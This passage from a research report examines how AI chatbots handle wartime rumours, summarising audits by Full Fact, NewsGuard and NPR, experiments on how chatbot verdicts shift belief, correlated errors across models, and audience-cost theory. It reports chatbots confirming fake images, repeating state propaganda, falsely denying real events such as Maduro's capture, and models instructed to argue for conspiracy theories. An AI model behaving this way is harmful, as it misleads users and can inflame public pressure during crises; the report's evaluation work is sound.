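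The review consists of chosen examples and contains no rate. *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), which ASL19 published later, reports that Grok's replies mentioned ASL19's fact-checking service, Factnameh, three times on 27 February and 147 times on 28 February. By 8 April the total had reached 560, in 17 languages. Many of these replies concerned a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab, where Factnameh had begun to verify footage within hours. These figures don't give an accuracy rate either, because ASL19 counted only replies that named Factnameh, but they do show that Grok could find and use a small fact-checker's work during the first days of a war.

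Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran a more systematic trial. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing their article, then again afterwards. The first round is useful because it tests the chatbots while a claim is circulating but before Full Fact has published its correction.

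In the first five months Full Fact identified 39 major errors. It doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown. Its list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after, and a single entry often covers several models. Most entries concern British politics and society, but seven or eight concern wars. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. ChatGPT mistook a scene from an Egyptian television series for real footage of an Israeli soldier. When asked about a clip of a fire in Glasgow, Grok said Iranian missiles had hit Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed the fire in Tel Aviv, but dated it to October 2024 and named an Israeli outlet and a street.

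Publishing a fact-check often led chatbots to correct their answers, but not always. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane corrected itself once the fact-check was online. But Grok still called the picture of the human chain real. It also corrected one error about Zohran Mamdani, then made another by saying he was not the mayor of New York.

OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. Full Fact had reached the models through an API, which software developers use, and OpenAI said that this was not the typical consumer ChatGPT experience. It also said that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files themselves. Full Fact's list gives the objection about links some support. Asked about an AI-generated picture of a rally in Wigan, ChatGPT identified it as a car boot sale and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the back of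 a bus, which suggests that neither model had accessed the picture. Still, people do paste links, and a chatbot that can't open a picture should tell the user so.

Google said that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a channel that most people don't use, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already available to search. Several of the errors also came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the three Gemini models, which Full Fact described as part of Google's most recent generation. X did not reply.

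### Tests built from known falsehoods

NewsGuard starts with claims it has already shown to be false and counts how often a chatbot repeats them. It normally writes three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a request for details that assumes the claim is true, and a request written as if by a propagandist, for example for a news story that spreads the claim.

In *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*, Blachez (2026) applied this design in April to Le Chat, the French company Mistral's consumer chatbot. All ten claims had circulated in March, and Russian, Iranian or Chinese state-aligned outlets had spread each of them. One was a rumour that the United Arab Emirates had attacked an Omani port with a drone to frame Iran. Le Chat repeated false information in 50% of its English answers and 57% of its French ones.

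The wording of the prompts accounts for most of Le Chat's errors. Of ten false claims in English, it repeated one when asked neutrally, six when the question assumed the claim was true, and eight when the user asked for propaganda. The French figures were one, seven and nine. Propaganda written on request may do harm, but it doesn't mislead the person who asked for it. Without those prompts, the error rate falls to 35% in English and 40% in French. The 10% rate for neutral questions comes from one wrong answer out of ten in each language, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

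One of the leading questions was which Iranian force had struck an Israeli military satellite centre on 9 March. Le Chat replied that it was either Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps or Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. Hezbollah had in fact hit a civilian facility belonging to a Luxembourg company. The reply did not correct the false description of the target and left open whether Iran itself was the attacker. A government choosing where to retaliate would need to know both who attacked and what was hit.

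Mistral did not comment on the April audit. The French armed forces, which also use its technology, told NewsGuard that their version is customised and has no internet access. In June, Euronews described a separate study in which four versions of Mistral's models each scored below 40% on detecting Kremlin narratives.

Two later NewsGuard audits used the same kinds of prompt. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) tested the free version of Claude at the end of April. When asked neutrally, Claude confirmed a claim that China had just announced oil deals with Gulf states in its own currency, citing the Tehran Times, which the Iranian government controls. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods in English and Mandarin. Five of the falsehoods were about Taiwan,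 and the rest were about international events such as the war in Iran.

NPR and NewsGuard's joint test of July 2026 used 30 questions, entered by hand into the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. Half the questions were leading, but none were propagandist prompts. NPR graded the answers using NewsGuard's fact-checks. It checked whether each answer opened correctly, accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and reached the right conclusion. Answers that met all three criteria counted as debunks, those that met none as complete failures, and the rest as muddled.

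Here are the four tests on questions that an ordinary user might ask, leaving out the propagandist prompts:

| Test | Chatbots | False claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blachez, April 2026 | Le Chat | 10 about the Iran war | Repeated in 7 of 20 English answers and 8 of 20 French ones |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | Claude | 10 pro-Iran, 10 pro-Kremlin | Repeated in 4 of 20 and 3 of 20 answers |
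| Lin and Blachez, July 2026 | 11 chatbots | 10 pro-China | Repeated in 24% of English answers and 33% of Mandarin ones |
| NPR, July 2026 | 6 chatbots | 15 from China, Iran and Russia | About three-quarters of answers debunked the claim |

The last two English results measure different things. NewsGuard's 24% is the share of answers that repeated a false claim. The quarter that NPR did not count as debunks includes muddled answers, some with useful warnings, so by NPR's standard fewer than a quarter of answers failed completely. NPR also tested only the most widely used chatbots in the United States, while NewsGuard's 11 included DeepSeek, Mistral and You.com, its three worst performers.

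The audit in two languages comes close to the test needed for a border crisis, which is to ask the same chatbot about the same disputed fact in both sides' languages. Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence when asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, but when asked in Mandarin, it said yes and cited China's state news agency. The chatbots repeated falsehoods about Taiwan in 33% of English answers and 38% of Mandarin ones, compared with 15% and 25% for claims aimed at the West, so the subject mattered at least as much as the language. NewsGuard's likely explanation is that foreign media report little of Taiwan's local news, leaving Chinese state outlets to supply the search results.

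NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, counting only total failures, where a chatbot did not challenge the false story at all or where every relevant link on the first page of search results repeated it. The chatbots failed less often. This standard is generous to the search engines, because a page with four false links and one good one passes even if the reader clicks on a false one. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google's debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

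Google disagreed with this method too. Its spokesperson said that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. The second point is fair for an average week, but questions about that week's false story may not be rare during a war.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in alarming results. It sells reliability ratings of news sites and, as Lacombled notes in *Misinformed AI*, products against disinformation, and an alarming audit helps advertise both. Its test claims also come from a proprietary database, so outsiders can't check whether it picked unusually difficult ones. The July test with NPR is some evidence that it didn't, since NewsGuard supplied the false stories and the chatbots still did well.

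### Why the rates differ

**The choice of questions** probably affects the measured error rate most. Suzgun and colleagues found that the better chatbots answered around nine in ten ordinary news questions correctly but did far worse when a question contained a false detail. NewsGuard tests only false claims that are already spreading. Its percentages would therefore overstate the error rate for all questions about a war, since most of those presumably concern things that happened.

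Studies also differ in what they count as an error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI that put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, but 90% failed once the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources. Neither figure measures how often chatbots confirm false rumours, since an answer can get a minor date wrong and still reject a false rumour.

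Images and video seem harder for chatbots to verify than written claims. Most of the errors found by Full Fact, BOOM and Factnameh concern images or video, while NPR and NewsGuard asked about written claims. A chatbot can compare a written claim with news reports, but a report that missiles hit Tel Aviv doesn't establish whether a particular video shows the strike. DFRLab found that Grok accepted an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings based on accurate reports by CBS News, Newsweek and CNN that Iran had attacked.

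How people word their questions is less certain. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends leading prompts on the grounds that some users ask chatbots to confirm what they already believe, then cite the answer. Some people must do this, but *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of threads in which X users tagged Grok, notes in its coding instructions that the query is "almost always a bare 'is this true?'". The error rates for neutral questions, which were the lowest in the Le Chat audit, are therefore probably the better guide for X. Private conversations may differ, since people can ask longer questions and follow them up.

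The way testers reach the chatbot also matters. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) explains that sending questions by program is faster and allows a larger test, but the auditor may be testing a copy that behaves differently from the real product. It recommends at least a small manual audit to check that the two behave alike. Comparing the two during Full Fact's trial, on the same day and with the same pictures, would have settled most of the dispute with Google and OpenAI.

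### False denials

Early on 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 am Eastern time, the magazine Wired asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. According to the extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen", and blamed the user's confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity answered that credible reporting did not support the premise. Marcus pointed out in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini did not make the mistake.

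Wired asked four chatbots one question each and two answered wrongly, which is too small a sample to estimate an error rate. Wired blamed the date at which the models' training data ended, which was September 2024 for that version of ChatGPT. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, disputes this explanation. The centre asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, and it searched the web and answered correctly. The model had almost certainly not changed in two days. More likely, the system had initially classified the question as not needing a search. Searches cost money and take time, so an automatic process selects which questions get one, and the companies don't disclose how it works.

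This failure differs from the one behind the cargo-plane rumour, where chatbots searched and found bad pages. It is also easier to fix, for instance by having chatbots search whenever a question concerns a military event.

The strike on the school in Minab killed 160 children and five members of staff on the first day of the war. When users asked Grok about footage of the strike, it also gave a false denial, saying the video showed a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. The German broadcaster DW found the Minab video genuine. Grok also wrongly said that photographs of the victims' freshly dug graves were taken in Jakarta. *AI on the frontlines*, from the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight, notes that real images were wrongly flagged as false throughout the early fighting. Suspicion is reasonable in a war with so many AI-generated fakes, but it will sometimes lead a chatbot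 to dismiss real evidence of an attack.

Reports of foreign troops are sometimes true too. In October 2024, South Korean officials said that North Korea was sending soldiers to Russia for the war against Ukraine. The Kremlin's spokesman dismissed early reports as fake news, and neither Russia nor North Korea acknowledged until April 2025 that the soldiers had fought. A chatbot that treated official denials as decisive would have been wrong for about six months, but it could have said within weeks that the deployment was probably real if it had weighed them against South Korean, Ukrainian and American statements.

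Tests made up only of false claims cannot detect false denials. A chatbot that answered "no" to every question would get a perfect score in NewsGuard's audits because it would never repeat a false claim. It would also have wrongly denied Maduro's capture, the strike in Minab and the North Korean deployment. A fair test would mix true and false reports from the same few days and measure the rates of false confirmations and false denials separately.

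### The trend and the missing rate

NewsGuard's regular audits form the longest series, but the results are too uneven to show a trend. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) puts the share of answers with false information at 18% in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. But *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) puts it at only 20% in July 2025, which means the share rose by 15 percentage points in one month. *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives more than 28%.

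Chatbots probably did not get that much worse in a month. Each round tests only ten claims, so a few hard ones can change the failure rate a lot. Counting refusals to answer, the rate was 40% in June 2025, the month of the cargo-plane rumour, and 25% in July. The July 2026 figure of 24% for English answers leaves out the propagandist prompts that NewsGuard normally includes, so it isn't comparable with the earlier figures.

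By mid-2026, the leading chatbots probably rejected most written falsehoods that fact-checkers had already covered, but they remained much less reliable with pictures and with claims that nobody had yet checked. Several of the models in these tests have since been replaced, and no one has run an identical test on their successors.

The most useful number for judging the danger of escalation is the share of real users' questions during a crisis that receive a false confirmation. To measure it, researchers would need a random sample of all users' questions during the crisis, the chatbot's answers, and a later judgement of whether each claim was true. These conversations are private, and the chatbot companies hold them. X, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not respond when NPR sought comment in June 2025 for its story on chatbots and the Israel–Iran war.

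Public replies on X could help researchers estimate how often chatbots err about wars under way. *Fact-check?* sorts Grok's replies to real requests by whether Grok affirmed the claim, rejected it, gave an unclear answer or declined to judge. An affirmation is an error only if the claim was false, so researchers would still have to establish the facts behind each affirmed claim.

Even a low error rate could produce many wrong answers. Nearly half of DFRLab's 130,000 posts dealt with misinformation and verification, or up to 65,000 replies in four days. If 1% of those were false confirmations, Grok would have published about 650, and at 10%, about 6,500. The real share could be well below the audits' figures, because many questions concern true events or rumours that somebody has already debunked. It could be higher in the first hours of a new rumour.

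## What a chatbot's confirmation does to belief

People's beliefs shift when a chatbot checks a claim for them, even if the chatbot is wrong. In the most direct experimental test, a false confirmation raised trust in a false headline by less than half a point on a five-point scale. This shift is small for each reader, so the effect on a crisis depends on how many readers see such answers and whether they treat agreement between chatbots as stronger evidence than it is.

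### Who sees the answers

Almost all the figures come from X, where the answers are public. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected English-language posts that asked Grok or Perplexity for a fact-check between February and September 2025. The latest version of the study covers 1,555,275 requests, according to *Fact-check?*, by Morgan Wack and Patrick Warren. In an earlier version, which had slightly more requests, fact-checks made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

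On 188 posts that professional fact-checkers rated, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok therefore did almost as well as another professional would have, but the low agreement among the professionals suggests that many of the posts had no clear answer. An earlier version of the study, with 100 posts, found a wider gap: the Grok bot that X users interact with agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time, compared with 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers. Grok did better than the bot on X when the researchers used it through an API.

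Few people see a typical Grok reply on X. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) took a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from the first three months after X let users tag Grok, a period that included the war between India and Pakistan. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. In the sample, 76.8% of users asked Grok something only once, and 1.5% asked five times or more. Requests for verification made up 17.8% of all requests, and general questions made up 36.6%.

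These small audiences often have no other fact-check to read. In a 10% sample of verification requests from January and February 2026, Wack and Warren found that only 3.3% of the posts people asked about carried a visible Community Note. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a note. It typically replied within a minute, while the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question. War and geopolitics was the largest named topic, and 3.0% of those posts had a note.

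Grok may also be weakening the notes. In a working paper described by Indicator, a publication about online deception, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that note requests, contributors, notes and ratings fell below their earlier trend in the three months after Grok's launch. Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how often users asked Grok about a post and the post's chance of getting a helpful note. Both findings could be right if Grok draws volunteers away from the programme without changing which posts those who remain choose.

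Where Grok gave a true-or-false verdict, it rated 51.4% of the posts true. That figure rests on Grok's own judgement, but when Wack and Warren had Perplexity check a sample, it agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts. Grok therefore commonly confirms posts on X, and its confirmations are usually defensible. But readers can seldom check them from the reply itself, because only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence.

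### True and false confirmations

Wack and Warren did not observe whether people believed the answers, so evidence on belief has to come from experiments. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, half of them false. They then questioned a chatbot about each headline and rated the headline again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1 with web search and opened each answer with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable. One version used left-leaning news outlets and the other used right-leaning ones. Participants used both versions in the first study and chose one in the second.

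The table gives the average change in trust on the five-point scale, with the first study before the second:

| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | +0.93, +1.09 | +0.45, +0.27 |
| False | −0.96, −1.02 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| Unverifiable | −0.63, +0.19 | −0.49, −0.66 |

When a chatbot confirmed a true headline, trust in it rose by about one point. Confirming a false headline raised trust by a quarter to a half as much, and the result in the second study was only just statistically significant. False denials had a larger effect than false confirmations, lowering trust in true headlines by about one point. If the same holds in a crisis, a chatbot that denies a real arms shipment may mislead its readers more than one that confirms an imaginary shipment.

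One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers randomised the headlines but not the chatbot's errors. The chatbot labelled 85% to 91% of false headlines correctly, so the ones it confirmed may have been unusually plausible. A cleaner test would show people the same false headline and randomly assign whether the chatbot confirms or rejects it. The headlines also concerned American politics, on which most participants already had opinions. They might have fewer opinions about whether a freighter landed in Iran, and could be easier to persuade.

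In the best-known earlier experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, some with fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, a model now long out of date. ChatGPT never called a false headline true, so the experiment did not test false confirmation. ChatGPT called four of the 20 true headlines false, and belief in those four fell by about 13 percentage points among participants who had to read its verdicts. Overall, ChatGPT's checks did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while checks written by humans did.

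ChatGPT gave uncertain answers about two of the false headlines, and belief in those headlines rose by 9 points. In two studies by He and colleagues, an "unverifiable" verdict instead lowered trust in false headlines. The conflict may be due to chance, because the ChatGPT result rests on only two headlines. The wording may also matter, because ChatGPT's uncertain answers often began with "It is possible that", which a hurried reader could take for a weak yes. Uncertainty is often the accurate answer on the first day of a rumour, so its effect on readers is worth testing with more headlines.

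Politics changes the effect in some studies. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that chatbot fact-checks improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional fact-checkers had in other research. When participants knew that a check came from Grok, their responses divided along party lines, which did not happen with Perplexity. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) likewise found that ChatGPT was less persuasive about economic misconceptions when people believed it was biased against their party.

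In the study by He and colleagues, the chatbot's perceived politics hardly mattered, and had no effect on how far the chatbot lowered trust in false headlines. Participants knew which news outlets each version used, but the chatbot had no famous name or owner. A well-known brand may provoke more partisan reactions than a list of sources. All these participants were American, so the experiments cannot show how people in a country at war would respond to a chatbot made by a company from a rival state.

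### Deliberate persuasion and correction

A chatbot told to mislead can have a larger effect on belief. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model the researchers had told to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. An automated check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

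Participants thought the model that promoted the theory gave them more new information and better arguments than the model that challenged it. This may be because they already found the theory half credible. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rumour because it seems plausible is in a similar position.

These effects are probably near the upper limit for an accidental false confirmation, which is usually one short reply not meant to persuade. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by only 4.6 points. One recent model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories. Neither result guarantees much protection during a crisis, because a chatbot that finds only unreliable pages may repeat their claims while still following an instruction to be accurate.

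Beliefs about recent events may also be less settled than beliefs about old conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested debunking conversations after the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk and suggests that they worked partly because beliefs were not yet firm and there was little evidence for any conspiracy. The same conditions might make it easier for a chatbot to strengthen a new false belief, though the study tested only debunking.

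Correction worked well in the laboratory. Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them, then gave them another conversation rebutting its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended below where it had started. But the correction reached the same people in the same session. A user who asks Grok about a cargo plane and then closes the app won't automatically receive a correction, and may never ask again.

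False confirmations may also change what people think more than what they post. In the same experiments, participants wrote mock social media posts after their conversations. Debunking greatly improved these posts, while promoting a conspiracy had little effect on them. If that pattern holds on X, fewer readers will pass on a false confirmation than its effect on belief would suggest.

People may spread a chatbot's view by choosing whom to listen to. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) placed 1,265 people in small online groups, some of which included a bot that gave accurate, personalised answers. Beliefs moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale with the bot, compared with 0.10 without it. Of those who met the bot, 70.2% chose to follow it at least once, and they also tended to follow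 people who agreed with it. The bot was always right, so the experiment showed accurate beliefs spreading, but Proma and colleagues warn that a malicious bot built the same way could plausibly amplify misinformation.

### How much a yes should count

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much a chatbot's yes should change someone's belief in a claim. It multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements.

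Suppose 5% of rumours about secret foreign arms shipments are true, and a chatbot confirms 90% of the true ones and 25% of the false ones, an error rate within the range the audits found. Out of 2,000 such rumours, 100 are true and 1,900 are false. The chatbot confirms 90 of the true ones and 475 of the false ones, so only 90 of its 565 confirmations, or about 16%, are correct.

The same calculation in odds is:

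Prior odds × likelihood ratio = (5 ÷ 95) × (90 ÷ 25) = 0.053 × 3.6 ≈ 0.19, or a probability of about 16%.

The chatbot's confirmation raises the probability that the rumour is true from 5% to 16%, so the rumour is still probably false. A reader who thinks the chatbot confirms 95% of true rumours and only 5% of false ones will use a likelihood ratio of 19 and arrive at 50%. That difference could be decisive for a government deciding whether to strike an airfield, or for voters who want it to.

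Ordinary use of Grok could encourage that mistake. If half of the posts people ask about are true, a chatbot with the same ratio of 3.6 is right 78% of the time when it confirms one. A user who has learned to trust it on ordinary posts may expect the same accuracy on a claim about a secret airlift, where only 16% of its confirmations would be right. The rate is lower because the airlift claim was much less likely to be true from the start, even though the chatbot is just as good at checking claims.

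Experiments do not show that most readers overestimate chatbots this badly. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, average belief in the conspiracy theories rose from about 55 to 69 points. Treated as probabilities, those averages imply a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. The comparison is rough, because averages can hide a few people who changed their minds completely and these ratings do not convert neatly into probabilities, but it suggests that the reader who reaches 50% is more credulous than the typical participant.

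Even 16% can be too high, because the calculation assumes that the chatbot has evidence the reader has not already counted. If the chatbot relies only on a viral post the reader has already seen, its yes adds no information, so the ratio is 1 and belief should stay at 5%. Grok's first confirmation of the cargo-plane rumour probably relied on posts on X, so it may have added no information for somebody who had just read them.

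### When several chatbots agree

A careful reader might ask two more chatbots. If all three confirm the claim and their errors are independent, the combined ratio is 3.6 × 3.6 × 3.6, or about 47, and belief should rise to 71%. If all three took the answer from the same article, the second and third add nothing and belief should stay near 16%. The reader sees three confirmations either way and may be unable to tell which case applies, since most answers on X name no source.

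Most real cases fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

Both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. At zero the errors are independent. At one, two equally accurate models always make the same mistakes. For the written answers of 15 openly available models, Gorbett and colleagues report a correlation of 0.25. The following table applies the formula to two of the chatbots in the example and assumes the same correlation on true rumours:

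| Correlation between errors | Both confirm a false rumour | Combined likelihood ratio | Belief after two confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 13.0 | 41% |
| 0.25 | 11% | 7.6 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 23% | 3.9 | 17% |
| 1 | 25% | 3.6 | 16% |

A correlation of only 0.25 removes about half of what the second chatbot would otherwise add. Gorbett and colleagues had the models judge fixed claims without searching the web, so correlations during a breaking story could be very different. If the same bad pages fill everyone's search results, the last two rows are probably more realistic. In an extreme test in *TriShieldRAG* (2026), every retrieved page was false, and three models from different companies agreed almost perfectly while giving wrong answers 99% of the time.

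Models often make the same mistakes even when they don't draw on the same pages. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. As chatbots improve, they should make fewer mistakes, but asking a second chatbot may be less likely to catch those that remain.

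A majority vote doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct models were sometimes outvoted. Somebody who asks several chatbots about a rumour and counts the answers could likewise ignore the one that found the airline's denial.

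Consulting chatbots from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors but made little consistent difference to how often both accepted a false claim. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that using a fact-checking model from a second family did not reduce the number of errors it shared with the first model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging. Of the combinations it tested, the mix of leading commercial models and openly available ones gave the most independent information.

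Disagreement between chatbots is often more useful to a reader than agreement, because it shows that at least one is wrong. It is also common. In the earlier version of the study by Renault and colleagues, Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated, and on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other rated it false. Five of the 11 chatbots that NewsGuard asked about the cargo planes did not repeat the claim, so a reader who consulted several had a fair chance of finding a warning, and a better chance than one who stopped at the first yes.

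### How much misinformation changes minds

Many researchers doubt that online falsehoods change many minds. Ceren Budak and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2024 that most people see little false content and that a small fringe with strong reasons to seek it out sees the most. On this view, people who read a false confirmation often believed the rumour already. Costello and colleagues also cite evidence that people are not generally gullible and that mass persuasion is difficult.

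On X, the original rumours almost certainly reached more people than Grok's mistakes did. If one in ten of Grok's verification replies during the Israel–Iran war was a false confirmation, that would be about 6,500 in four days. At the median of 44 views each, they would have had about 286,000 views in all, less than half as many as Jackson Hinkle's single post about a Chinese jet full of military aid. Grok's real total could be much higher, because a few widely seen replies can outweigh thousands of obscure ones.

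DeVerna and colleagues also found signs that people's existing beliefs influence whether they use a chatbot. Some participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdicts. Those who looked were 29 percentage points more likely to believe false headlines than those who did not, even where ChatGPT had correctly called the headlines false. Correct verdicts seem unlikely to have caused so large a gap. More probably, people already inclined to believe a headline were more likely to check it.

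Prior belief cannot explain every effect, however. DeVerna and colleagues and Renault and colleagues each randomised who saw the chatbot's answers in part of their experiments, and beliefs still changed. People who ask about a rumour may also be less certain than those who repeat it. Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure, and false arguments substantially changed their beliefs.

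Low average exposure is also less reassuring during a war than in an ordinary month. Most people who saw the AI-generated airport video probably never read any of Grok's replies about it. But those who did may have included journalists or people with large followings, and a view count is a poor measure of their influence.

Private conversations could matter more than public replies because, although only one person sees each answer, that person asked for it and probably reads it closely. To test fairly how these answers affect belief, researchers would recruit people during a real crisis, record what they believed before they asked a chatbot about a rumour, and ask again once the facts were known. They would also need a comparison group that saw the rumour but didn't ask a chatbot, to separate the chatbot's effect from the rumour's.

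## How public belief puts pressure on leaders

People who believe that a foreign power has joined their enemy may demand a response, and a leader who refuses may lose political support. It is uncertain how often this pressure changes what governments do. The best-known theory of such pressure, audience costs, applies only when a leader has already made a threat. A rumour about foreign weapons is more likely to create pressure by making people angry at an apparent provocation, which can happen without an earlier threat.

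### Punishment for backing down

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, which grow as the public confrontation continues. The leader also loses whatever is in dispute, even by conceding on the first day.

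Fearon thought that these costs affect a crisis in two ways, as Snyder and Borghard explain in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011). A public threat shows the other side that a leader is determined, because it exposes the leader to punishment for retreating. It can also lock the leader in, because if retreating would bring severe enough punishment at home, fighting becomes the better option even for a leader who did not want to fight at first. If both leaders lock themselves in before either learns how determined the other is, war can follow.

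Suppose that, in the missile example, the prime minister has promised on television to bomb the airfield if the third country's missiles arrive. Many voters then ask a chatbot, read that the missiles have arrived, and expect the bombing. The prime minister must now either bomb the airfield or persuade them that no missiles have arrived.

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs, using experiments inside opinion surveys. Some respondents read about a president who threatened to use force abroad and then did not, and others read about a president who stayed out from the start. Respondents thought worse of the president who made the empty threat, and worse still if he had also made a show of force. Those who disapproved tended to mention inconsistency, lost credibility and incompetence.

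Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, questioned what this comparison measures. They pointed out that people may dislike an empty threat because the leader didn't follow through or because the leader threatened force at all. They call the second reason a belligerence cost, and a leader who fears it will be slower to make threats. Hawks tend to worry more about broken threats and doves about belligerence, so a retreat that angers one leader's supporters may please another's. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs* (2019) also challenges the experimental support for the theory, on the grounds that the stories respondents read mixed different reasons for disapproval.

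Trager notes in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare the political damage from backing down with the damage from going to war, though a leader has to weigh the two. A prime minister who would lose ten points of approval by leaving the airfield alone will probably still leave it alone if bombing it would mean losing fifteen.

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague, so the threats didn't commit them to a particular action. The public cared more about whether a policy was sound than about whether it matched an earlier speech. The Suez crisis of 1956 involved the clearest ultimatum among the crises they studied, yet the threatening side backed down and escaped punishment at home. They found no clear case of a public that had opposed military action and then punished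 its leader for failing to carry out a threat, which would be the best evidence for the theory.

An experiment with 1,001 Americans supports the point about vagueness. Respondents read about a fictional North Korean chemical attack on Okinawa that killed 650 American troops and 1,400 Japanese civilians. A president who responded without nuclear weapons lost approval if he had explicitly threatened a nuclear response, but not if he had warned that "all military options" were on the table.

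Audience costs may matter more than the historical record suggests, because leaders who expect to be punished for breaking a threat will avoid making it. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates these costs from how states behaved in real disputes, and finds that they depend partly on press freedom and historical rivalry. But a chatbot's false confirmation could expose a leader to them only if the leader had publicly threatened to respond to a specific act and the rumour was that an enemy had committed it.

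### Anger at a provocation

Most rumours will arrive when a leader has made no such promise. The public can still punish the leader for inaction if people think another state has attacked, cheated or humiliated their country. Snyder and Borghard distinguish this from audience costs, and find much more evidence for it. In 1898, for example, the British public was incensed to learn of French encroachments on the Nile and demanded strong action. The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, was inclined to be more flexible and had not yet committed himself.

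Words alone may provoke this anger. Steiger argues in *Transnational audience costs* that belligerent rhetoric from a rival state's leader makes people think worse of that state, which leaves their own leaders less room to cooperate with it. A report that the rival has sent missiles might have a stronger effect, although Steiger studied speeches, not rumours.

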